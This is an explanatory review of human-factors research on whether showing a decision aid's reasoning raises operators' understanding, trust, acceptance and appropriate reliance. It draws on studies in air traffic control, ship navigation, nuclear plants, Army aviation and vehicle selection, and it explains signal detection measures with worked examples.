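# Transparency and acceptance in human-AI teaming: does explaining an AI's advice make operators trust it more?

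## What do transparency, trust and acceptance mean, and how are they measured?

In human-AI teaming, a person and a software system work together. The software does part of the analysis or action, and the person answers for the result. In air traffic control, power plants, hospitals and the supervision of unmanned vehicles, the software is often a decision aid, which computes a course of action and presents it to an operator, who decides whether to follow it. Designers of these aids commonly assume that operators who see the reasons behind advice will trust it more, and that operators who trust it more will follow it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested this assumption in simulators and laboratories. Their results are hard to compare, partly because the researchers mean different things by "transparency" and "trust".

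In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) gave 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden simulated conflicts, such as two aircraft converging at the same altitude, along with a decision aid's advice for resolving them. They graded the controllers' responses to the advice. If the aid recommended turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right, a controller could accept the advice, nudge it (by adding five degrees, say), adjust it (by turning the aircraft left instead) or change it (by giving a new altitude instead of a heading). Only the Swedish simulation had a button for rejecting the advice outright.

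Acceptance means carrying out advice, either unchanged or with small changes. A controller who sends the advised 15-degree turn, or changes it to 20 degrees, has accepted the advice, but one who sends the aircraft left has not. Researchers can measure acceptance from a log of button presses, but the log contains very little information about why the controller pressed the button.

Understanding, trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance can each change without the others changing. Adding a diagram of the conflict to advice that the controller would have followed anyway raises only understanding. A colleague's story about a bad recommendation may lower the controller's trust, but the controller keeps following the advice because a busy shift leaves no time to work out an alternative. Heavier traffic can increase acceptance for the same reason, without changing trust. Appropriate reliance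 means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it depends on the advice as well as the person. If a software update makes the aid less accurate and the controller still accepts all of its advice, appropriate reliance gets worse even though the controller has not changed.

Westin and colleagues measured several of these things separately. The simulator paused after each response, and the controllers rated their agreement with the advice from 0 to 100. They then rated on six-point scales whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have, and whether they could understand why it suggested that solution. The researchers also recorded workload, response time, and the difference between the separation the aid proposed and the separation the controller achieved. None of these measures covers trust or distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice.

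### Trust as an attitude

Much of this research takes its account of trust from Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004), which aimed to clarify inconsistent uses of the term. Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help a person achieve their aims when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it.

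They place that attitude in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A controller who has seen the aid get most of its turns right believes it is competent. That belief leads to a favourable attitude, which is trust, and trust inclines the controller to follow the next recommendation. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, and accepting a single piece of advice is one instance of it.

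Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Operators may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Reliance also depends on their workload, their confidence in their own skill, and their situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Anyone who equates trust with reliance will interpret every rise in acceptance as a rise in trust, even when operators accept more advice only because they are busier.

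Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance is unwarranted. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. With a decision aid, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification, and the controller who turns the aircraft 20 degrees instead of 15 doesn't fit neatly into either category.

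In their terms, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. They also define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in an aid's accuracy barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions. With high specificity, a controller might trust the aid's headings but doubt its altitudes. On this account, an explanation that raises trust helps an operator who trusts the aid too little but harms one who already trusts it too much.

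Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed correlations from earlier studies and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more, because the average correlation across people was quite low. This is consistent with Lee and See, who expected the link to be imperfect, and a comparison between people can't show what happens when one person's trust rises or falls. But it does mean that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what operators did. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, make the same point to researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds explanations for AI output. A survey of that field, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found that questionnaires and behaviour disagreed in several experiments.

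Trust questionnaires have some validity. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the commonly used Trust in Automation Scale on a range of AI applications. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on the 12-item scale and on a three-item short form both shifted when the experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. People may not act on that intention, however, and the review warns that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot establish good judgment. Trust may also not be a single quantity. *To trust or distrust AI* (2025) re-examined a questionnaire meant to measure one thing and found that the answers fell into two groups, trust and distrust. If that finding holds up, a single total can hide the fact that an operator both trusts and distrusts a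 system to some degree.

### Transparency and its three levels

Transparency is how far a system shows the operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Some authors instead define it as a state of the operator. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes it as the operator's awareness of an autonomous system's actions, decisions, behaviour and intentions. If transparency is awareness, transparent systems improve understanding by definition, and no experiment could find otherwise. Westin and colleagues treat transparency as a property of the system, so its effect on the operator can be tested.

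A widely cited scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 and Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, later extended. It sorts the information into three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the system is doing: its current state, goals and plans. For the 15-degree turn, the screen would show the new heading and the aim of keeping the two aircraft apart.
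- Level 2 covers why: the reasoning and the constraints behind the plan. The screen might mark the headings that would bring the aircraft into conflict, so that the controller can see why a smaller turn won't do.
- Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast. The screen might give the distance at which the aircraft should pass and a margin of error for the wind.

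The SAT levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends them and projects their future state. Each stage in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but the SAT levels are independent, so a designer could show the forecast without the reasoning. Experimenters have still tended to add the levels cumulatively. A study with a simulated robotic pack mule, one of several experiments on unmanned vehicles that used the model, tested displays with level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three plus uncertainty. If a benefit first appears when the forecast is added, this design can't show whether it comes from the forecast itself or from its combination with the other levels.

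An explanation is narrower than transparency because it gives the reasons for a particular piece of advice, along with that advice. A map of unsafe headings that stays on the screen all day provides transparency without explaining any one recommendation. Bhaskara also describes a broader model, by Lyons, in which a robot shows operators the information it has about them as well, such as their fatigue or who is responsible for which task.

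Researchers use two methods to check whether transparency produces understanding. In the pack-mule experiment, participants answered factual questions about the robot's reasons and its likely future state. Westin and colleagues instead asked controllers whether they could understand the suggestion. These methods can give different results, because a person can feel sure they understood and still fail the factual questions.

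### Telling right advice from wrong

Appropriate reliance needs a measure that acceptance can't supply, since an operator who accepts everything also accepts all the right advice. Signal detection theory provides one. It separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the person's general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. (The correct rejection rate is whatever remains of the wrong advice.) Two numbers follow:

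d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In these formulas, z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. The formulas assume that the operator finds each piece of advice more or less convincing and accepts any advice above a threshold. Right advice is on average d′ standard deviations more convincing than wrong advice. The response bias c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means a low threshold and a tendency to agree. The formulas also assume that right and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they are.

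An invented example shows what information the two numbers add. An aid gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 75 are right. At first, the operator accepts 80% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09. The designers then add explanations, and the table shows two possible results. The half pieces of advice in the table are averages over many sessions.

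| | Baseline | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 60 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| All advice accepted | 70 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.77 |

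Case A is what designers hope for: the operator accepts more of the right advice and no more of the wrong. In case B acceptance goes up by 12.5 and correct decisions by 2.5, and a study that reported only those two figures would call the explanations a success. Yet the operator now accepts 15 pieces of wrong advice instead of 10 and has become slightly worse at spotting errors. Accuracy rose because three quarters of the advice was right to begin with, and with an aid like that some extra agreement pays off whether or not it comes with any discernment. An operator with the baseline d′ could reach between 78 and 79 correct decisions just by lowering the threshold, which is better than case B. (Agreement can also go too far. Accepting all 100 pieces unread yields 75 correct decisions, exactly the baseline score.)

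Case B looks even worse when errors are weighted by the harm they do. Compared with the baseline, it has 7.5 fewer wrongful rejections and 5 more wrongful acceptances. If accepting wrong advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the operator was better off before the explanations. That is easy to imagine in air traffic control, where rejecting a good turn may take the controller some time and a little extra work, while accepting a bad one can bring two aircraft too close together.

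*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for setting the threshold. The paper counts a caught error as a hit, the reverse of Berger and colleagues' labels, but the same reasoning applies. For a decision aid, the best threshold is the ratio of wrong to right advice multiplied by the ratio of their stakes. With 25 wrong to 75 right and equal stakes, the best threshold is one third. The operator should then accept a piece of advice unless the impression it makes is more than three times as likely to come from wrong advice as from right. If wrong advice carries three times the stakes, the best threshold rises to 1 and the best c is zero. A negative c is therefore not a fault in itself. The paper treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

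d′ is hard to estimate in experiments where the advice is rarely wrong. An operator who rejects all five pieces of wrong advice has a false alarm rate of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds one half to the count of false alarms and one to the total, which turns 0 out of 5 into 0.5 out of 6, or about 8%. With so few cases, one more false alarm would still change d′ considerably, so the paper advises estimating it across several test items.

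### What researchers count

The results of these formulas also depend on which advice is counted. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks from skin cancer to fake videos, and counted only the cases in which a person's initial answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicates that people were reluctant to take advice.

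For the same decisions, the bias changes sign when all the advice is counted, including advice that matched people's initial answers. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and most of the time people had already reached the same answer. If people keep an answer that the AI shares, as Berger and colleagues assume, the hit rate becomes about 82% and the false alarm rate about 55%. That makes d′ about 0.79 and c about −0.52, which indicates a tendency to agree with the AI. Counting only disagreements isolates the influence of the advice, whereas counting all the advice measures how often people end up with the AI's wrong answer. The second measure may be more useful for safety, but it does not show that the advice swayed anyone.

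In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the fullest recent audit of these measures, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that researchers have mostly judged how people use AI by measuring trust, which does not reveal whether people rely on it appropriately. The review can't show how often researchers across the field measure trust when they mean reliance, because it included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance from behaviour. It kept 22 of 729 search results. Nine of the 22 also asked participants how much they trusted the system. Eight reported how often people's decisions matched the AI's, which rises equally whether people follow good advice or bad. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can improve even as people get worse at telling good advice from bad, as case B shows. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured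 under-reliance, so disuse has had less attention than misuse.

Measures of appropriate reliance also vary. Ten of the experiments used relative AI reliance, which is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Nine used relative self-reliance, which is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. But the review's formula for over-reliance divides the number of switches from a right answer to a wrong one by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. On Berger and colleagues' averages, that formula gives about 8%, while the false alarm rate is 20%.

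Measuring relative reliance also requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Westin and colleagues' controllers responded to the advice without answering first, as they probably would at work, so a controller who accepted a 15-degree turn may have been about to make that turn anyway. Twenty of the 22 experiments also recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, for tasks such as judging hotel reviews or identifying birds.

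## Does showing an AI's reasoning help operators understand it and perform better?

Operators who can see why a system acts as it does usually understand it better. They may also perform better, but this is less certain and depends on the task, the display and the time they have.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Operators in these experiments responded to a system's proposals, supervised automated agents, or only monitored them. With more transparency, operators who responded to proposals or supervised agents tended to have better situation awareness and perform better, without a higher workload. The reviewers did not extend this conclusion to operators who only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the type of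 agent, and how far designers had built the extra information into the display that operators already used. Because this was a narrative review, it does not estimate the size of these effects.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, were less impressed by the experiments based on the SAT model. Performance only sometimes improved from one level of the model to the next. Most of the effects on workload were weak, and one experiment with a robot found no effect on situation awareness. They also noticed that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, so two experiments on "level 2" may have tested different things.

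### Navigators and nuclear crews

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators on a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024). The display was developed through several earlier studies. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to learn what they need to know to avoid a collision under the international rules, then refining the design in workshops with five navigators.

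The 34 navigators interpreted the system's display in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display's four levels of transparency differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and the data it was using. If a ship were crossing from the right, for example, such a display could show only the decision to give way and the planned turn, or it could also mark the ship as a collision risk and give the speed and distance behind that judgment.

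Transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness and raised workload, but transparency cancelled its effect on comprehension, so navigators could still follow the system's reasoning when there was a lot going on. However, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution in applying the design to time-critical work. Because the navigators were reading a display, the experiment is good evidence about understanding, but it can't show whether they would have stepped in sooner to prevent a collision.

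Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, used a more realistic setting, running three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In two of the experiments, crews performed better when displays revealed the automation that acts on single components. This included interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions, and the controllers and protections that adjust or shut down equipment. In the other experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures itself and dedicated "agent displays" showed its activity, but crews did not perform better with these displays.

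The crew's role may explain the difference. Component automation can change what the plant does while the crew is still running it. If a valve won't open because of a hidden interlock, the crew may look for a fault that isn't there, and a display that shows the interlock saves them the search. The Boeing 737 MAX also had hidden automation, a flight-control function called MCAS that its developers deliberately ran in the background, and Skraaning and colleagues discuss the aircraft's fatal accidents as a failure of transparency. But once automation carries out the procedures, the crew mostly watches, and van de Merwe and colleagues' favourable conclusion did not cover operators who only monitor. Licensed crews also know the procedures already, so a display of the current step may tell them little new.

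The agent displays are another possible cause. They gave the crew another place to look, and the review found that results varied with how well designers integrated the information. Skraaning and Jamieson changed the type of automation and the type of display together, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations. One way to test this would be to show the procedure automation's activity within the ordinary plant displays.

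Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that behaves like an agent. A decision aid falls between their two cases, since it works out a whole course of action, as procedure automation does, but leaves the operator to carry it out. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in the talk *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, summarized their results more negatively, saying that as the automation became more capable, disclosure was associated with the worst performance, although trust was better calibrated.

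### Two meta-analyses with different answers

A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walter and Wickens combined results from 81 studies and found large average effects. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives the effect on error rate as −0.99. If that is a standardized difference, the usual unit in this kind of work, errors fell by about one standard deviation when designers introduced or increased transparency. The average participant with the more transparent system would then have made fewer errors than about 84% of those with the less transparent one.

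Errors fell less when the automation failed (−0.44) than in routine work (−1.02). On the same scale, trust rose by 0.81 and dependence on the automation by 0.45. Dependence rose more during failures (0.92) than in routine work (0.22). This doesn't seem to mean that people were following wrong output, because errors should then have gone up instead of down.

Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, part of a University of Toronto dissertation, reached a much more cautious result. It included 46 experiments, drawn from 660 articles on transparency and another 629 from their reference lists. Each experiment had to be a randomized controlled trial, put participants in a situation with some uncertainty and vulnerability, and measure performance, trust, workload, situation awareness or reliance. It also had to provide transparency by disclosing information about the automation, and to make a comparison that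 Rajabiyazdi had defined in advance. Rajabiyazdi grouped these comparisons by whether the designers had added one, two or more than two types of information, each compared with a control display without them.

Thirty of the 46 experiments measured task performance, but many reported their data in a form that Rajabiyazdi couldn't use or compare. One of the resulting analyses pooled ten experiments, eight of which had participants with intermediate skill. Based on those ten, Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that "we cannot conclude that, on average, transparency intervention improves task performance".

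The two meta-analyses differ in the experiments they included and the outcomes they measured. Sargent and colleagues counted many forms of transparency, including accounts of how the system works, confidence ratings and the raw data behind a prediction. They also pooled experiments that introduced transparency with experiments that increased it. This gave them many more studies, but their average combines different designs. Rajabiyazdi compared only displays that differed by a set amount of information, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves few experiments. One outcome, error rate, measures accuracy alone, while the other, task performance, can also include speed. If reasons make operators slower but more accurate, a measure that combines speed and accuracy could show no change.

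An average benefit may still exist even though the ten experiments failed to show one. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and had not pooled the data on workload or situation awareness. But the analysis weakens the case for using Sargent and colleagues' average as designers would most like to, to predict how one more piece of information will affect a new system. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one system to the next. If so, even a good average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular display.

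Rajabiyazdi's own experiment produced no evidence that explanations improved people's performance, workload, trust or reliance decisions. Twenty-four chemical engineering students used a machine-learning model to help them judge whether a part of a hydraulic system needed replacing now, soon or not at all. They saw a graph of how much each feature had counted towards the model's conclusion, the decision rules it had followed, or both. In the same talk, Rajabiyazdi also cites a 2019 experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which people reported understanding a model better, but performed worse, when they saw more of its workings.

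### Army aviators and an extra panel

One recent result against transparency comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) concluded that transparent displays had raised operators' workload. They had expected the displays to lower it, because an operator who can't see why automation acted has to divert attention to working it out.

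The participants were 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each performed four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: switching off warning lights, tuning a radio on spoken instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of the tasks and performed them about as well as a slightly better than average novice. A model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system picked the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the system returned a task to the aviator.

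The researchers varied how transparent the system was and whether handoffs were voluntary or forced. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviators partly change how the system made its decisions. In the opaque condition, they saw only a set of switches. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest handing over or taking back a task, and the aviator decided. With forced handoffs, the system transferred the task without the aviator's approval. Every aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations.

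The researchers assessed workload by combining ten measures, including two questionnaires, pupil size, heart rhythm and scores on the four tasks. Transparency significantly affected the combined measure (p = .002, η² = .35), where η² is roughly the share of the remaining variation that the display accounts for. The method of handoff had no significant effect on its own (p = .205), but it changed the effect of transparency (p = .006, η² = .29).

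The aviators did not feel busier, though. Neither the questionnaire after each session nor the ratings they gave every 30 seconds differed reliably between the displays. The difference came from two performance measures, multitasking efficiency and the score on the warning lights, which the researchers had counted as workload by treating worse performance as a heavier load. According to their text, both got worse with the transparent display. Their own table of averages has them getting better:

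| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

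(Vogl and colleagues print the performance scores and the gaze figures with a minus sign because they reversed them for the analysis. The table here removes it.)

The results for situation awareness have the same problem. The simulator froze at intervals and the aviators answered questions about what was going on. Transparency had a significant effect on the combined measure (p = .005, η² = .29), and the researchers write that the opaque display gave better comprehension and better projection of what would happen next. The averages match the text on comprehension, but aviators scored far better on projection with the transparent display. Swapping the labels "opaque" and "transparent" would make the projection, multitasking and warning-light figures match the text, but the comprehension figures would no longer match. Until the laboratory resolves this, the experiment is evidence that the panel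 made a difference, but only weak evidence about whether it helped or hurt.

The effect of the handoff on situation awareness is clearer (p < .001, η² = .58). Comprehension was higher with voluntary handoffs under both displays. The choice of questions may explain part of this effect. One question was which tasks the system had automated in the previous round, which an aviator who had flipped the switches would naturally remember. A question about projection was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with understanding the automation.

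The researchers measured trust by combining a questionnaire with the share of time that aviators left tasks to the automation and the time they spent looking at automated tasks. After adjustment for each person's general tendency to trust machines, transparency had no significant effect on the combined measure (p = .098, η² = .11), but voluntary handoffs raised it (p = .002, η² = .34). Neither feature made a reliable difference to either part of the questionnaire. After correction for the number of tests, the only difference in an individual measure was that aviators looked at the automated fuel task less when they had handed it over voluntarily (p = .049). The researchers interpret this as trust, but it could also mean that people hand over the tasks they least want to watch.

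Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation, and transparency only in training or on demand. The comprehension scores give some support for voluntary handoffs, but the data don't justify hiding the panel. The experiment also has little bearing on explanations that come with a piece of advice, because the panel showed when the system would take over a task but didn't help operators judge whether the system had tuned the radio correctly.

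### When the extra information pays off

Many experiments on transparency provide a recommendation together with the information behind it, so they don't show what effect the information would have alone. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the two. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, both with and without recommendations. One group saw no additional information, another saw a medium amount and a third saw a high amount. The information and the recommendations were both sometimes inaccurate.

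Recommendations made participants faster and more accurate. More information also made them faster and lowered their workload, but it significantly improved the accuracy of their choices only when they also had a recommendation. This was despite participants without a recommendation examining the information more closely, possibly because they had more to gain from it. Recommendations also made participants worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate, which signal detection theory calls lower sensitivity.

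Short's summary of the literature cites several experiments in which transparency did not improve accuracy, but none in which it reduced it. This is too favourable to transparency, because Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, mention research in which people used automation less accurately because transparency made them more inclined to agree with it.

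Whether transparency helps depends partly on time. The navigators took longer to understand the collision-avoidance system when they saw its reasoning, but in most of the experiments that Gegoff and colleagues cite, transparency made decisions faster or didn't affect their speed. Operators need time to read the reasons if they use them to check the advice, but they may save time if they take the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice is sound and check less. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found such a case in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, where participants checked less and decided faster but were no more accurate. Tatasciore and Loft report in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that time pressure can also make people use a decision aid less accurately and feel a higher workload.

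How information is displayed matters because every separate panel competes with the operator's other work for attention. The nuclear crews' agent displays and the Army aviators' workload panel both added something to watch, and the researchers did not report the benefit they had expected in either case. A controller could see unsafe headings drawn around the aircraft on the radar picture, without looking away to read about them. No experiment described here showed the same operators the same information both ways, so the case for building it into the existing display rests on comparisons between studies.

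An explanation also has to give the operator something to check the advice against. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of transparency in a simplified task of avoiding collisions at sea. Participants performed better when the instructions explained which attributes of the situation the aid used. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. A person who knows which attributes the aid uses can look for things it leaves out, whereas they have to take a confidence figure on trust. But participants who knew the attributes also complied with the aid more, so some of their improvement may have come simply from agreeing with it more often, as in case B earlier.

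In Short's own two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people used a snow forecast to decide whether to close a school. They were supposed to close it if more than six inches fell. The forecast was right 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data. Whether the data could reveal an error depended on its cause. In one experiment, the forecast missed because weather is hard to predict, and the raw data agreed with it even when it was wrong. In the other, the algorithm miscalculated, and a careful reader could see that the data and the forecast didn't match. Short found only trends, which suggested that the raw data helped most with the less reliable forecast. Gegoff and colleagues found a similar pattern with uninhabited vehicles. Transparency improved accuracy when the advice was right 65% of the time, but not when it was right 90% of the time and there were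 few errors to find.

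## Does greater transparency make operators trust advice more and follow it more often?

Greater transparency usually makes operators report somewhat more trust. Its effect on how often they follow advice is harder to determine, because operators who can see that advice is wrong should follow it less. The best evidence that transparency increases both trust and acceptance comes from a simulated task that one group of researchers in Australia has used many times. Two US Army reports and a study of nurse scheduling offer less support for this effect.

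### Choosing an uninhabited vehicle

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two vehicles for each of 200 search missions. The better choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The weights of these three capabilities varied between missions, and conditions along the route, such as rain, changed some of the scores. A decision aid called the Recommender did the same calculation and named one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or pick the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

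The Recommender was right on 75% of missions, and the researchers warned participants that it was only reasonably reliable. The low-transparency display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each capability by varying the size of the rows in a table. The high-transparency display also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each capability, and bar graphs showed how it had calculated the scores. If the Recommender had adjusted for rain, a rain symbol appeared above the bar with the amount added or subtracted. Each participant completed 100 missions with each display.

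These graphs made the Recommender's errors visible. The rain symbol was missing if the Recommender had left out the rain, and the number was wrong if it had miscalculated the effect. But participants couldn't safely reject advice whenever they saw an error, because on 10% of the missions with correct advice, the Recommender had made an error that did not change which vehicle was better.

| | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size (ηp²) |
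|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% | .34 |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | no effect |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | .16 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | .18 |
| Rated trust (1–5) | 2.41 | 2.60 | .05 |
| Time for a correct decision (seconds) | 11.7 | 10.7 | .09 |
| Rated workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | .07 |

(ηp² has the same meaning as η² in the Army aviators' results. One table in the paper prints the two hit rates the other way round. The figures here follow its text and its more detailed breakdown.)

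Participants accepted about 71.5% of all recommendations, right or wrong, with low transparency and 75% with high transparency. The increase came from right recommendations. In 100 missions, the number of right recommendations they rejected (disuse) fell from between 10 and 11 to about 7, while the number of wrong ones they accepted (misuse) stayed at about 7.

Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, but they didn't catch more errors because they also became more inclined to agree. The formulas given earlier predict that correct rejections would have risen by about five percentage points if response bias had stayed at −0.25 while d′ rose to 2.15.

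If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm, it was sensible for operators to become more willing to agree. An operator's threshold for accepting advice equals e raised to the power c × d′. Calculated from the group averages, it fell from about 0.64 to 0.43, closer to one third, which is the best threshold when the harms are equal and the advice is right three times out of four. If accepting wrong advice does much more harm, operators would do better to keep their original threshold and use the clearer display to catch errors.

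The aid was no better than the people it advised. In 20 practice missions without it, participants chose the right vehicle 83% of the time. With the aid, they were right about 82.5% of the time with the low-transparency display and about 86.5% with the high-transparency one. Practice came first, so some of the gain with high transparency may be due to experience. The low-transparency aid seems to have saved participants a couple of seconds per mission without improving their accuracy.

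Trust rose by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale but stayed below the midpoint. On average, participants leaned towards disagreeing that they trusted the Recommender, yet they accepted nine out of ten of its correct recommendations. Transparency also had a much larger effect on the hit rate than on trust. That may partly reflect measurement, since a hit rate based on 75 decisions is steadier than the answers to a six-item questionnaire. Still, the difference gives little reason to think that participants accepted more advice mainly because they trusted the aid more. Making better choices could even have raised their trust. Participants got feedback after every mission, so they knew they were choosing correctly more often with the transparent display, and they may have given the aid some of the credit.

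### Stating how confident the system is

Sixty-seven of the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and in each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right. Yet overall, participants who saw the labels had about the same accuracy, speed, workload and trust as the 64 who didn't.

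Participants did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its right advice, against 87% when it was somewhat confident, and they decided almost two seconds faster. But they rejected only 64% of its wrong advice, against 74%. The 64% figure is the less reliable of the two because it comes from just five wrong recommendations per block. Sensitivity hardly differed. Such a label indicates how often advice is wrong but doesn't help the operator find which recommendation is wrong. The two labels appeared equally often, so the extra agreement on half of the missions cancelled out the extra caution on the other half.

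Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft did not find the interaction they had expected between the labels and the graphs. They thought a "somewhat confident" label could prompt a participant to look for an error, which the graphs would make easier to find. Among participants who saw the labels, trust also did not rise significantly with transparency (2.52 to 2.62, compared with 2.29 to 2.58 among the others). The difference between the two increases was not significant either (p = .20), so we cannot conclude that confidence labels cancel the effect of transparency on trust.

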